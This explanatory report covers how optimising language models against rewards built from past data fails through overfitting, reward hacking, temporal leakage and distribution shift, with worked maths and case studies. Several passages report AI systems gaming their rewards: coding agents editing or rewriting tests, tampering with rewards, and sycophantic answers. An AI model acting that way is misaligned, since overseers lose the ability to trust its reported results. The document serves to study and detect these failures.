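# Overfitting and reward hacking when language models are optimised against rewards computed from past data

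## Rewards computed from past data and the four ways they mislead

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then usually adjust it for a purpose such as answering customers, repairing software, forecasting events or writing trading rules. To adjust it, they need a number for how good each output is, but they can rarely measure what they really want, the true objective, on demand. An expert may need an hour to check whether a customer got correct advice, and nobody can grade a forecast of next year's inflation until next year. So developers compute a score from records they already have, such as old ratings, clicks, market prices, election results and the tests that programmers wrote for earlier bugs.

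A historical reward is a score for a model's output that comes from data older than the training run. Once developers train a model to maximise it, it is also a proxy reward, the score that training optimises in place of the true objective. A proxy reward can rise throughout training while customers get no better advice or a trading rule loses money.

### How developers optimise a model against a score

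Researchers call a language model a policy when they treat it as a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, a program scores them, and an algorithm changes the network's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The cycle then starts again with the changed policy. Small changes add up, so developers commonly subtract a penalty for drift. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, gives the usual form:

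training reward = score − λ × KL(new policy ‖ starting policy)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · ln( P(y) / Q(y) ), summed over all outputs y

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the starting policy answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" half the time and the optimised policy answers "yes" 90% of the time. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. Two identical policies give zero. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives about 0.51 nats, so KL divergence is not a distance in the strict sense. In the direction the penalty uses, the divergence grows steeply when the new policy favours outputs that the starting policy almost never produced.

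Best-of-n selection does not change the model's weights. The model writes n answers to the same prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 (a row of numbers from Lambert's *Rejection Sampling*), the user receives the first. If developers then fine-tune the model on the selected answers, the method is called rejection sampling. Selection alone still shifts the policy, by a KL divergence of ln n − (n−1)/n nats. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) took n as high as 60,000, or about 10 nats. It also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a KL figure from one method is a poor guide to the other.

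Developers can also search over prompts or programs. A model reads what happened in earlier trials and rewrites the prompt, and the procedure keeps the versions that score best. *GEPA* (2025) describes a prompt optimiser that works this way. Across six tasks, it beat GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer attempts at the tasks. This kind of search is optimisation against a score, so a reward computed from past data carries the same risks here as it does when the weights change, even though someone tuning prompts may not think of it as training.

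### Four kinds of historical reward

The most familiar rewards computed from past data come from reward models. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. A bank might train one on two years of its staff's choices between draft replies, then use it to score any new reply, including replies unlike any the staff saw.

A backtest simulates how a strategy or forecaster would have done on past data. If the model writes rules for trading shares, a program can replay ten years of daily prices and calculate the profit.

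To train a model to forecast, developers ask it questions whose outcomes they already know. In October, for example, they ask whether a central bank would raise its interest rate by the previous June. The reward is higher the closer the model's probability is to the actual outcome.

For software, the reward often comes from tests that a programmer wrote when fixing a bug in the past. These tests fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. The model receives the old code, tries its own repair, and earns a reward of 1 if the tests pass.

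Known outcomes and tests are narrow rewards, though they look much more solid than a reward model because no network has to guess what a rater would have thought. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes all such rewards as lossy compression, in which very different outputs get the same score. A checker that looks only at the final answer cannot distinguish a valid proof from an invented one. A lucky guess about the central bank scores as high as a well-reasoned forecast, and a repair that handles only the tested inputs scores as high as a real one.

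### Four failures with one symptom

Suppose a language model writes share-trading rules and is rewarded for how well they perform in a backtest over 2010 to 2020. The highest-scoring rule makes 30% a year in the backtest but loses money in live trading. This could happen for at least four different reasons.

The rule may buy on days when prices happened to rise in that decade. This is overfitting, which means gaining score from chance patterns in the recorded data that do not recur in new data.

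If a trading simulator charges nothing for trades, a rule optimised in it may trade thousands of times a day. This is reward hacking, which some researchers call specification gaming. It means gaining score through a systematic fault in the reward, without doing the intended task. The fault is present in every year the simulator can replay, so testing the rule on other years in the simulator produces the same false profit.

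Rewards can also mislead through temporal leakage, which is the use of information from after the moment when the model has to decide. For example, a language model whose training text includes the news of 2020 may write a trading rule that sells everything in February of that year, just before the pandemic crash. The prices and arithmetic are correct, but the profit is no evidence that the rule works, since no trader had that news in time.

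Finally, the rule may have been sound in the decade the data covers and stopped working afterwards, perhaps because it depended on low interest rates and rates rose. This is distribution shift, a difference between the data used to compute the reward and the data the model is later used on.

A holdout set is data that developers keep out of training and selection so that they can use it for an unbiased test. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

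| Failure | What the proxy reward does | What happens on new data | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Rises on the records used for optimisation | The proxy reward itself drops | Score the result on a holdout set from the same period |
| Reward hacking | Rises, on fresh records as well | The proxy reward stays high; the true objective stalls or falls | Measure the true objective directly on a sample, and read the outputs |
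| Temporal leakage | Is too high from the start | The proxy reward drops for events after the knowledge cutoff | Compare scores before and after the cutoff |
| Distribution shift | Rises, and holds up on a holdout set from the same period | Performance drops as conditions move away from the records | Score the result by date, with the most recent data apart |

The most common check, a holdout set drawn at random from the same records, detects only overfitting. In the trading example, the holdout set also contains the free trades, the remembered crash and the low interest rates.

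Writers differ on where to draw the line between overfitting and reward hacking. Lambert's *Over Optimization* distinguishes overfitting from over-optimisation. An overfitted model does worse on held-out examples of the same task under the same measure, whereas an over-optimised model truly improves on an imperfect measure. His examples include long, confident answers that score well and help nobody. He also notes that preference data can reinforce agreement with the user, which was the problem with OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of the same problem, in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample. Both views are coherent, but Lambert's is more useful for someone running a training process because the remedies differ. More records of the same kind reduce overfitting but do not correct a simulator that leaves out trading costs.

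### When is a proxy open to hacking?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

proxy(π) < proxy(π′) and true(π) > true(π′)

A reward is hackable if a change that increases it can reduce the true value. For example, suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe in this example, because any set of rooms it ranks above another is worth at least as much to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2).

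Their main theorem is discouraging. If the set contains all policies, including those that choose at random between actions, the only safe pairs are trivial ones, in which the proxy ranks policies just as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. Finite sets always allow some non-trivial safe pairs. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a pair counts as hackable if a bad step exists anywhere, whether or not training would take it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) similarly objects that hackability does not determine whether the resulting policy is good or bad.

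Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, offer a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward on what a base policy does, where the base policy might be the model before optimisation. Reward hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. In one of their test cases, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true objective is a short total commute. The two are correlated under ordinary driving, but reinforcement learning on speed broke the correlation and made commutes longer than under the base policy. The same pattern appeared in their simulations of pandemic control and blood-glucose regulation, and in a language model trained on a reward model.

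This gives a developer something to measure, namely whether the optimised model beats the starting model on the true objective. It also explains why a good correlation on old outputs is weak reassurance, since optimisation moves the policy away from them. But the threshold is lenient. A model would pass if training raised its reward score and left its true performance exactly where it started, even though it has hacked its reward by the broader definition in this report.

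### How selection makes a harmless error harmful

A proxy does not need a glaring fault to mislead. Let each output have a true value X, and let the proxy reward be X + Z, where Z is independent normal noise with mean zero. Over a thousand outputs taken at random the noise nearly cancels, and the average proxy reward is close to the average true value. Now keep only an output with a very high proxy reward. It probably got there partly by being good and partly by being lucky. If X is normal as well, Gao and colleagues show that the expected true value is

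mean of X + (proxy reward − mean proxy reward) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise has the same variance as X, the fraction is one half, so a selected output that scores 3 above the mean is expected to be worth only 1.5 above it. The gap widens with harder selection, and an output that scores 6 above the mean is expected to be worth only 3 above it. If better measurement cuts the noise to a quarter of the variance of X, the output that scores 3 above the mean is expected to be worth 2.4 above it.

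Under these assumptions, optimisation still helps because the expected true value keeps rising with the proxy. The harm comes when someone plans as if the true value were 3, or rejects another output with a carefully measured value of 2. The expected true value can fall only if the error takes some other form. Gao and colleagues did see the true value fall in their experiments, which researchers call overoptimisation, and concluded that independent normal noise could not fully explain the results.

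El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of excessive optimisation depends on the tail of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur. Such optimisation is either useless for the true goal or harmful to it. Harm is more likely when the tail is long, because selecting the highest scores also selects any huge errors that produced them.

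### Goodhart's law and its variants

In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms behind the law, which only partly match the failures above.

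Regressional Goodhart occurs when a measure combines signal with noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for noise. Every inexact measure has this problem. When the noise comes from a limited set of records, the result is overfitting.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the rated data, a reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and the policy will then hack the reward by lengthening its answers past the point of any use. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart to the step from interpolation to extrapolation, and adds that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. Extremal Goodhart is easy to confuse with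 distribution shift, since in both cases the model works on data unlike the past data. Optimising less helps with extremal Goodhart, because optimisation itself moved the outputs, but it does not help when the shift has an outside cause, such as a change in interest rates.

Causal Goodhart arises when someone acts on a measure that correlates with the goal without causing it. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which doesn't increase what the pupils know. A coding model that edits the test file does the same thing, and this is also reward hacking. They also describe windmills that alter the wind their builders had measured. Similarly, a trading rule that places very large orders moves prices that the backtest treated as fixed, and so creates its own distribution shift.

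Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. For example, if sellers learn that a shopping assistant's reward depends on reviews, they can post false ones. Gao and colleagues extend the term to a policy that actively manipulates its proxy, though in 2022 they thought their models were too weak to do this. By 2026, Wang and colleagues listed rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the typical exploits of coding and tool-using agents. Adversarial Goodhart leads to reward hacking when the manipulation corrupts the reward, and appears as distribution shift when outsiders change their behaviour after the model is in use.

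Temporal leakage does not fit this scheme. Goodhart's law concerns measures that fail when they are optimised, but leakage makes the reward misleading before any optimisation. A model that has read about an election will "forecast" the winner at the first attempt. Training on that reward then strengthens its recall of the news and may not improve its forecasts of future elections.

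## Building the reward from records

Most records that developers turn into rewards are partial. A bank's log, for example, holds customers' ratings of the replies its old system sent, but nothing about the replies it could have sent instead. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who learns the payout only of the slot machine he plays. Thumbs-up ratings also exist only for answers that a user chose to rate, and citation counts only for published papers. A history of share prices is unusually complete, because it shows every share's price each day whether or not a particular trader bought it.

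One consequence is poor coverage. If the bank's old system never offered a refund, the log holds no evidence of how customers respond to one, and any score a reward model gives that offer is an extrapolation. Commercial translation services are an extreme case. Lawrence, Gajane and Riezler (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Learning for Machine Translation* that these services mostly show only the translation their system ranks highest, because trying others would mean showing users worse ones. The log then holds only one translation of each sentence.

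Records also have confounding, where some circumstance affected both what the system showed and how well it did. Suppose the bank's system sent short replies to simple questions and long ones to complaints. Customers with complaints give low ratings whatever the reply, so a reward model fitted to the log learns that short replies are better. More records from the same system would strengthen the false pattern.

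### Matched pairs in Meta's AdLlama

AdLlama is a language model that Meta trained on past click rates to suggest new wordings for Facebook ads. An ad's click rate depends on its image, its audience and the kind of business as well as on its text, so there was a risk of confounding. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) reduced this risk by comparing ads that had the same image, title and targeting but different text. The records contained such ads because an older Meta tool had let advertisers submit several human-written texts for one ad. The team kept English texts of 100 to 1,000 characters that Facebook had shown at least 2,000 times. From these they made about 7 million pairs and marked the text with the higher click rate in each pair as preferred.

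They then fitted a reward model to the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula, where r₁ and r₂ are the model's scores for the two texts:

P(text 1 preferred to text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

A lead of one point corresponds to a probability of 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so anything that adds the same amount to both, such as an attractive image, cancels out. The team also tried a pointwise reward model, which predicts the click rate of a single text. It was worse at ranking similar texts, though they give no figures. This is probably because a pointwise model can greatly reduce its error by recognising that a text advertises a restaurant rather than a house, which does not help it choose between two wordings for the same restaurant.

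Even the pairwise model picked the preferred text in only about 57% of held-out pairs, against 50% for guessing. Some of its errors probably come from chance variation in clicks. If two texts have true click rates of 3.1% and 3.3% and Facebook shows each of them 2,000 times, they would get 62 and 66 clicks on average. The difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 11, so the worse text would get more clicks about a third of the time, and the pair would then have the wrong label.

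Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), a team at the Chinese shopping platform Taobao, measured the damage from this kind of noise in *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization*. They trained models on pairs of product titles and tested them on pairs with many views. Accuracy was 52.3% after training on products with at most 100 page views and 57.6% after training on products with more than 500. Their first full model, trained on 50,000 pairs without regard to page views, beat the human-written title in only 42.1% of live comparisons.

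Matching also leaves some confounding in place. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference in clicks within a pair directly to the text. But the tool that produced their records did not show the texts at random, because Meta had built it to find and favour the text that engaged people most. If it showed one text to users who were more likely to click than those who saw the other, the researchers would attribute to the wording a difference that came from the audience.

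The team started from a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat that they had already trained to imitate curated ads. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximise the reward model's score minus the usual KL penalty and a length penalty, which they added because the model tended to write texts that were too long. PPO reliably raised the score, but after a certain number of steps the texts became repetitive or irrelevant, which the team attributed to overoptimisation. They decided which version to keep using scores from a second reward model, fitted to a different part of the records, and a small set of human preferences.

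### What the AdLlama test measured

Meta then ran an A/B test for ten weeks from 16 February 2024. It randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to receive suggestions either from AdLlama or from the imitation model AdLlama started from. Advertisers could use, edit or ignore the suggestions. After adjustment for past click rates and other characteristics, those with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view (p = 0.03), roughly a rise from 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% interval from under 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size. Total clicks rose, and the number of views did not detectably change.

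Because assignment was random, confounding in the training records cannot explain this result. Training on historical clicks produced more clicks in live use than imitation alone did. That is strong evidence for this field, where many gains appear only on the records used to produce them. However, the test does not isolate the effect of better wording, because advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more text variations. Meta's delivery system favours the variations that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more variations to choose from.

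The test provides much less evidence about value. Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report no purchases or profits. They acknowledge in a footnote that the click rate is a proxy for the conversion rate, the number of purchases per view, which they did not use because purchases are rare and the figures are noisy. If the extra clicks came from people who were curious but bought nothing, an advertiser who pays by the click would be worse off. The extra variations suggest that advertisers liked the suggested text, but they don't show whether it increased sales. Nobody measured whether Facebook's users found the ads useful or misleading.

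### Estimating a new policy's reward from logs

Some logs come from a system that chose at random among possible responses and recorded the probability of each choice, called its propensity. Developers can then estimate how a new policy would have done without fitting a reward model. The method is inverse propensity weighting:

estimated reward of π = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × wᵢ, with wᵢ = π(yᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(yᵢ | xᵢ)

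Here xᵢ is a logged prompt, yᵢ the response, rᵢ its reward, π₀ the old policy and π the new one. A response gets more weight if the new policy would produce it more often than the old one did.

Suppose the bank's old system chose replies at random, sending A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and that 80 customers received A and 20 received B. Reply A satisfied 40 customers and reply B satisfied 14, and each satisfied customer counts as a reward of 1. A new policy would send A 20% of the time and B 80% of the time. Each record of A therefore gets a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and each record of B a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The estimated average reward is (40 × 0.25 + 14 × 4)/100 = 0.66, which matches the result of applying the satisfaction rates of 50% for A and 70% for B to the new mix.

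The method removes confounding only if the propensities are right. If staff had picked the replies after hearing the customer's tone of voice, which the log does not contain, no formula could recover the propensities from the log. The old policy must also have had some chance of producing every reply the new one might produce. The estimate is unstable when propensities are small. If the old policy sent a reply once in a thousand cases and the new policy always sends it, each record of that reply gets a weight of 1,000, and one unusually high rating can determine the estimate.

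### How optimisation exploits the estimate

The estimate is correct on average for a policy fixed in advance, but it becomes unreliable when an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest estimate.

Suppose every logged reward is −1, so the old policy's estimated reward is also −1. If a new policy never produces any of the logged responses, each of them gets a weight of zero, and the new policy's estimated reward is 0. This is higher than the estimate for any policy that sometimes produces a logged response. The new policy's responses may be far worse, but the log contains none of them.

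When all rewards are positive, the search instead favours policies that repeat the logged responses, good or bad. Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, named this problem propensity overfitting. Their example, stated here in rewards rather than losses, has k prompts and k responses. The right response to a prompt earns 2 and any other earns 1, and the old policy chooses uniformly, so every propensity is 1/k. If no prompt occurs twice in the log, a policy can learn to repeat the logged response to each one. With k = 1,000, every record then has a weight of 1,000 and the estimated reward is at least 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 2. Subtracting 2 from every reward leaves the true ranking of policies unchanged, but a policy that avoids every logged response now gets an estimate of 0 and ties with the best possible policy.

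A holdout set from the same log exposes the policy that repeats logged responses, because it has not memorised the held-out ones, but may not expose the policy that avoids logged responses. If that policy writes responses the old system almost never wrote, a second log will probably contain none of them either, and the estimate will stay at 0. In this respect, propensity overfitting can behave like reward hacking.

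The average weight is a better check. Its expected value is 1 for any fixed policy, so an average near 0 suggests that the policy avoids the recorded actions, and one well above 1 suggests that it repeats them. Swaminathan and Joachims ran the conventional method on a dataset in which each item had 22 possible labels. When they expressed the scores as positive losses, which correspond to negative rewards, the method chose policies with an average weight of 0.000 that got 17.3 labels wrong per item, worse than random guessing. When they shifted the same losses to be negative, the policies got 2.2 wrong per item.

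### Repairs to the estimate and their costs

Swaminathan and Joachims proposed dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

self-normalised estimate = Σ rᵢwᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The result is a weighted average of observed rewards, so it always lies within their range. If every logged reward is −1, any policy that gives some probability to at least one logged response also scores −1. On the 22-label dataset, the new method got about 2.1 labels wrong no matter how the losses were shifted.

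The self-normalised estimate has a small bias, which shrinks as the log grows. It also makes training harder, because the denominator involves every record at once. Lawrence and colleagues warned that this creates a memory bottleneck for neural networks. They also proved that a policy can still exploit the estimate by keeping some probability on one record with the highest reward and giving none to any record with a lower reward. The estimate then equals the highest reward in the log, even if the policy puts the rest of its probability on responses that nobody has rated. Normalising can even add to the problem when the old policy could not have produced some of the new policy's responses. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) shows that a policy can then raise its estimate by moving probability away from the logged data, since this shrinks the denominator.

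Another common fix is weight clipping, which replaces any weight above a limit M with M. This prevents a few records from dominating the estimate, but it introduces bias. In the bank example, clipping at 2 lowers the estimate for the new policy from 0.66 to 0.38. That is below the old policy's 0.54, so the comparison would favour the worse policy. With negative rewards, clipping biases the estimate upwards, because it shrinks the penalties on responses that the new policy favours. A lower limit gives a steadier estimate but a larger bias.

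Subtracting a baseline β from each reward and adding it back after the weighting is often better than self-normalisation:

baseline estimate = β + (1/n) × Σ wᵢ(rᵢ − β)

The additive control variate estimate is unbiased for any β fixed in advance. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that with the best β and a large enough log, its error is no larger than that of the self-normalised estimate. The difference can be negligible if the old and new policies are close. The proof is about evaluating a given policy, though, and a policy that never chooses the logged actions would receive an estimate of β.

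Lawrence and colleagues preferred to combine the weights with a reward model that scores responses outside the log. In a German-to-English translation test, reweighting alone raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, by 0.67 points, and the best combined method raised it by 2.02. Their rewards came from the reference translations rather than from users, and their translation system was a type of linear model that neural networks have since replaced. The combined method also relies on a fitted reward model, so it has all the weaknesses of one.

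### Why long answers make logs less useful

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, the word fragments that make up text. Suppose a new policy gives every token of a logged 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old policy did. The weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If each probability is 5% lower, the weight is about 0.00004. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) adds that companies selling access to a model through an interface often don't reveal these probabilities. The paper's method avoids using them by giving more weight to logged answers that are close in meaning to what the new model writes. It did better than the older estimators in the paper's experiments, but it still needs logged answers that resemble the new ones.

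Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested how well logs rank language models, using 4,961 real user prompts and five policies, one of them deliberately unhelpful. Self-normalised weighting ordered pairs of policies correctly only 38% of the time, worse than chance. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision) from under 1% of the log to over 80%, but accuracy rose only to 47%.

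They attribute the weights' failure to poor coverage. For policies that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of logged answers were of a kind that the new policy would typically write. Even stable weights cannot provide evidence about answers missing from the log. The ranking was right 94% of the time on average when each policy instead wrote fresh answers and a cheap automatic judge, calibrated on a small labelled sample, scored them. The labels came from GPT-5, an OpenAI model, so this accuracy measures agreement with GPT-5 rather than with users. That caveat matters less for the weights' failure, because the weights were meant to recover the same labels.

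### Old tests as rewards

A test suite is also a partial record. A programmer who fixes a bug writes tests with that fix in mind, and no one records the other fixes that would have worked. A model that finds one of those other fixes may get no reward.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an idea of how often this happens. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects, each with the tests that accompanied the original change. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates after three experts reviewed each candidate for faulty tests and unclear descriptions. In the new audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

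| Finding | Share of the 138 audited problems | Number of problems (calculated from the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand details of one particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests check for features that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Any material flaw | 59.4% | 82 |

One set of tests imports a function called *get_annotation*, a name that does not appear in the problem description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails before the tests begin. In another case, the original change fixed three bugs but the description covers only one, so a model that follows the description exactly fails the tests for the other two.

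OpenAI audited only problems that a model had trouble with, so the figure of 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It found 82 flawed problems, which is 16% of the 500 in the benchmark, but it left 362 unaudited. The audit is also a poor guide to the opposite error, where tests accept a wrong repair, because a model tends to pass problems with such tests.

OpenAI was checking an evaluation, but the same tests would do harm if used as a reward. If they reject every attempt, the model learns nothing from that problem. It is worse when a few attempts pass, because training then reinforces whatever made them pass, which may be a lucky guess at a hidden name, unrequested extra work or a memory of the historical fix.

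### Choices when building the reward

Developers who still control data collection should randomise some of it. Chen and colleagues showed each product's titles to users with equal probability, so every propensity was known and only chance could give one title a better audience than another. They also ran the test twice in parallel and gave half weight to pairs of titles whose order differed between the two runs. Together with a better way of generating titles, this turned the early failure into a 1.11% relative gain in click rate over human-written titles. Random logging gives some users worse outputs, but a company can limit this by randomising a small share of traffic among responses that staff have already approved.

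When the records already exist, comparing matched pairs removes many confounders at once, as in AdLlama. This works best if both members of a pair had similar audiences over the same period and enough views for the difference to exceed chance. For code, the equivalent is to run several independently written correct repairs against the old tests and discard or rewrite any test that a correct repair fails.

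The remaining approach is to limit training to outputs that the records cover, for example by letting the model choose from a short list instead of optimising free text. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) describes a health coach whose logged choices were which tool and which writing style to use. With so few options, at most 0.29% of the weights exceeded a clipping limit of 50, although the propensities were estimates. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (2025) learns which prompt to use for each user and leaves the language model unchanged.

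For free text, Landesberg and Narayan advise against relying on logs unless at least 70% of the logged answers are typical of the new policy. In their tests, only near-copies of the old policy met that condition. A policy that differs more from the old one needs new ratings, so the bank would have to offer refunds to some customers before it could reward a model for offering them.

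## Keeping later information out of the reward

A developer who trains a model in October to predict a central bank's June decision has to limit it to what was known in May. The as-of date is the last day whose information the model may use. Temporal leakage, in which later information reaches the model, can come from the model's weights, a search tool, the way the questions were chosen, or the files that come with a task. Developers have to check all of these sources, because fixing one does not fix the others.

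### Outcomes in the model's memory

Later information is hardest to keep out when it is stored in the model's weights. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on 2,000 questions about financial markets between January 2022 and June 2023, such as Nvidia's closing price on 15 March 2022. Prices within 1% of the true figure received full marks, and those within 3% received half. The models averaged 85% on prices and 90% on the direction and size of price trends. A model that recalls this much has little need to analyse a company when asked to predict its share price in 2022.

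Coding models also seem to recall old tasks. In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) gave two versions of Claude Sonnet the text of each bug report in SWE-bench Verified and asked which files the fix would change. The models saw neither the code nor a list of files. Claude 3.5 named every correct file for 65% of these reports, compared with 12% of reports from five other popular Python projects. Memory may not explain the whole gap, because fixes in the other projects may tend to change more files. That would fit the smaller gap in how often the model named at least one correct file, which was 73% compared with 43%.

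OpenAI found more direct evidence in its audit of the same benchmark. Every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem description, for some tasks. Models trained on a problem were also more likely to pass, because they could use details from training that the tests require but the description omits.

One precaution is to use only events after the model's knowledge cutoff, but stated cutoffs are approximate. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers and don't guarantee that the model knows nothing later. The date may cover only pretraining, while preference data collected later adds newer facts. In one example, a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between Presidents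 Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, since the press had discussed a visit in October.

One suggestion is to leave a margin of a few months after the model's stated cutoff or, more strictly, to use only events after its release. Even then, a developer should check the system prompt, the instructions a company adds to every conversation, because it may contain later information. The prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's stated cutoff was November 2024.

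### Trading profits before and after the cutoff

Li and colleagues also tested what happens to trading results once recall stops helping. They ran five published trading agents (FinMem, FinAgent, QuantAgent, FinCON and TradingAgents) on GPT-4o, which has a cutoff of October 2023. The agents traded shares from the NASDAQ-100 index in two periods. In the second and third quarters of 2021, which the training data covers, the market rose 13.8%. In the second half of 2024, after the cutoff, it rose 13.4%. The team compared total returns and the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk:

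Sharpe ratio = (average return − risk-free return) / standard deviation of returns

Total return was 50% to 72% lower in the later period, depending on the agent, and the Sharpe ratio was 51% to 62% lower. These are relative falls, so an agent that made 40% in 2021 and 20% in 2024 would show a 50% fall in total return.

Leakage probably explains some of this, but one pair of periods cannot show how much. Two periods with the same market return can differ in which shares rose and how steadily, and the agents' designers may have tuned them to the earlier market. In a further test that supports the leakage explanation, the researchers removed or altered news events, replaced prices with averages or random walks, and changed the financial indicators, yet between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. The data clearly had limited influence on the predictions. The agents may have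 been recalling the outcomes, or they may have been relying on a general assumption that large American technology companies do well, since all ten shares in this test belonged to such companies.

Statistical corrections for the number of strategies tried may not catch a profit that comes from the language model remembering what happened in the test year, because that profit recurs every time a program replays the year.

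### Measuring leakage from the gap between two dates

The usual check for leakage compares scores on events before and after the cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can raise a false alarm. They tested five leading models on forecasting questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff. If the documented dates are right, no outcome can have been in the training data. Yet when they split each model's questions by date, four of the five models did significantly better on the older half, which an auditor would normally read as leakage. The more likely explanation without leakage is that models know more about the world near their cutoff, and that knowledge becomes outdated.

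They measure error with the Brier loss, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For each question they calculate the gap between its resolution date and the model's cutoff. If the gap is negative, the question resolved before the cutoff and the training data may contain the answer. Leakage is then

average of (honest loss − observed loss), over questions with a negative gap

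The honest loss is the loss the same model would have if it used only legitimate information, and nobody can observe it for these questions. Zhang and Stadie prove that scores alone are compatible with any amount of leakage, from zero to the maximum the scale allows, and more questions do not narrow the range. A model whose scores are the same before and after the cutoff may therefore still have used leaked information. Estimating the leakage requires a reference from outside the backtest.

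A sudden jump in the loss at the cutoff date indicates leakage, because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. This test assumes that the documented date is about right and that the loss would not jump there without leakage. The test also measures leakage only for events close to the cutoff. Extending the estimate to older events requires a further assumption, which did not hold on the coding data in the same paper.

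The alternative is a control model that cannot have seen the outcomes, such as one with an earlier cutoff:

leakage = (target's later loss − its earlier loss) − (control's later loss − its earlier loss)

Suppose a model's average loss is 0.14 on questions that resolved before its cutoff and 0.19 on comparable later ones, while the control's loss goes from 0.18 to 0.20. The estimated leakage is 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03, and the leakage-adjusted loss is 0.14 + 0.03 = 0.17. The control may be weaker overall, but without leakage its performance has to change over time in the same way as the target's. The estimate can depend heavily on which control is used. For Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, it was not significantly above zero with GPT-5 as the control, but rose to 0.055 with the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

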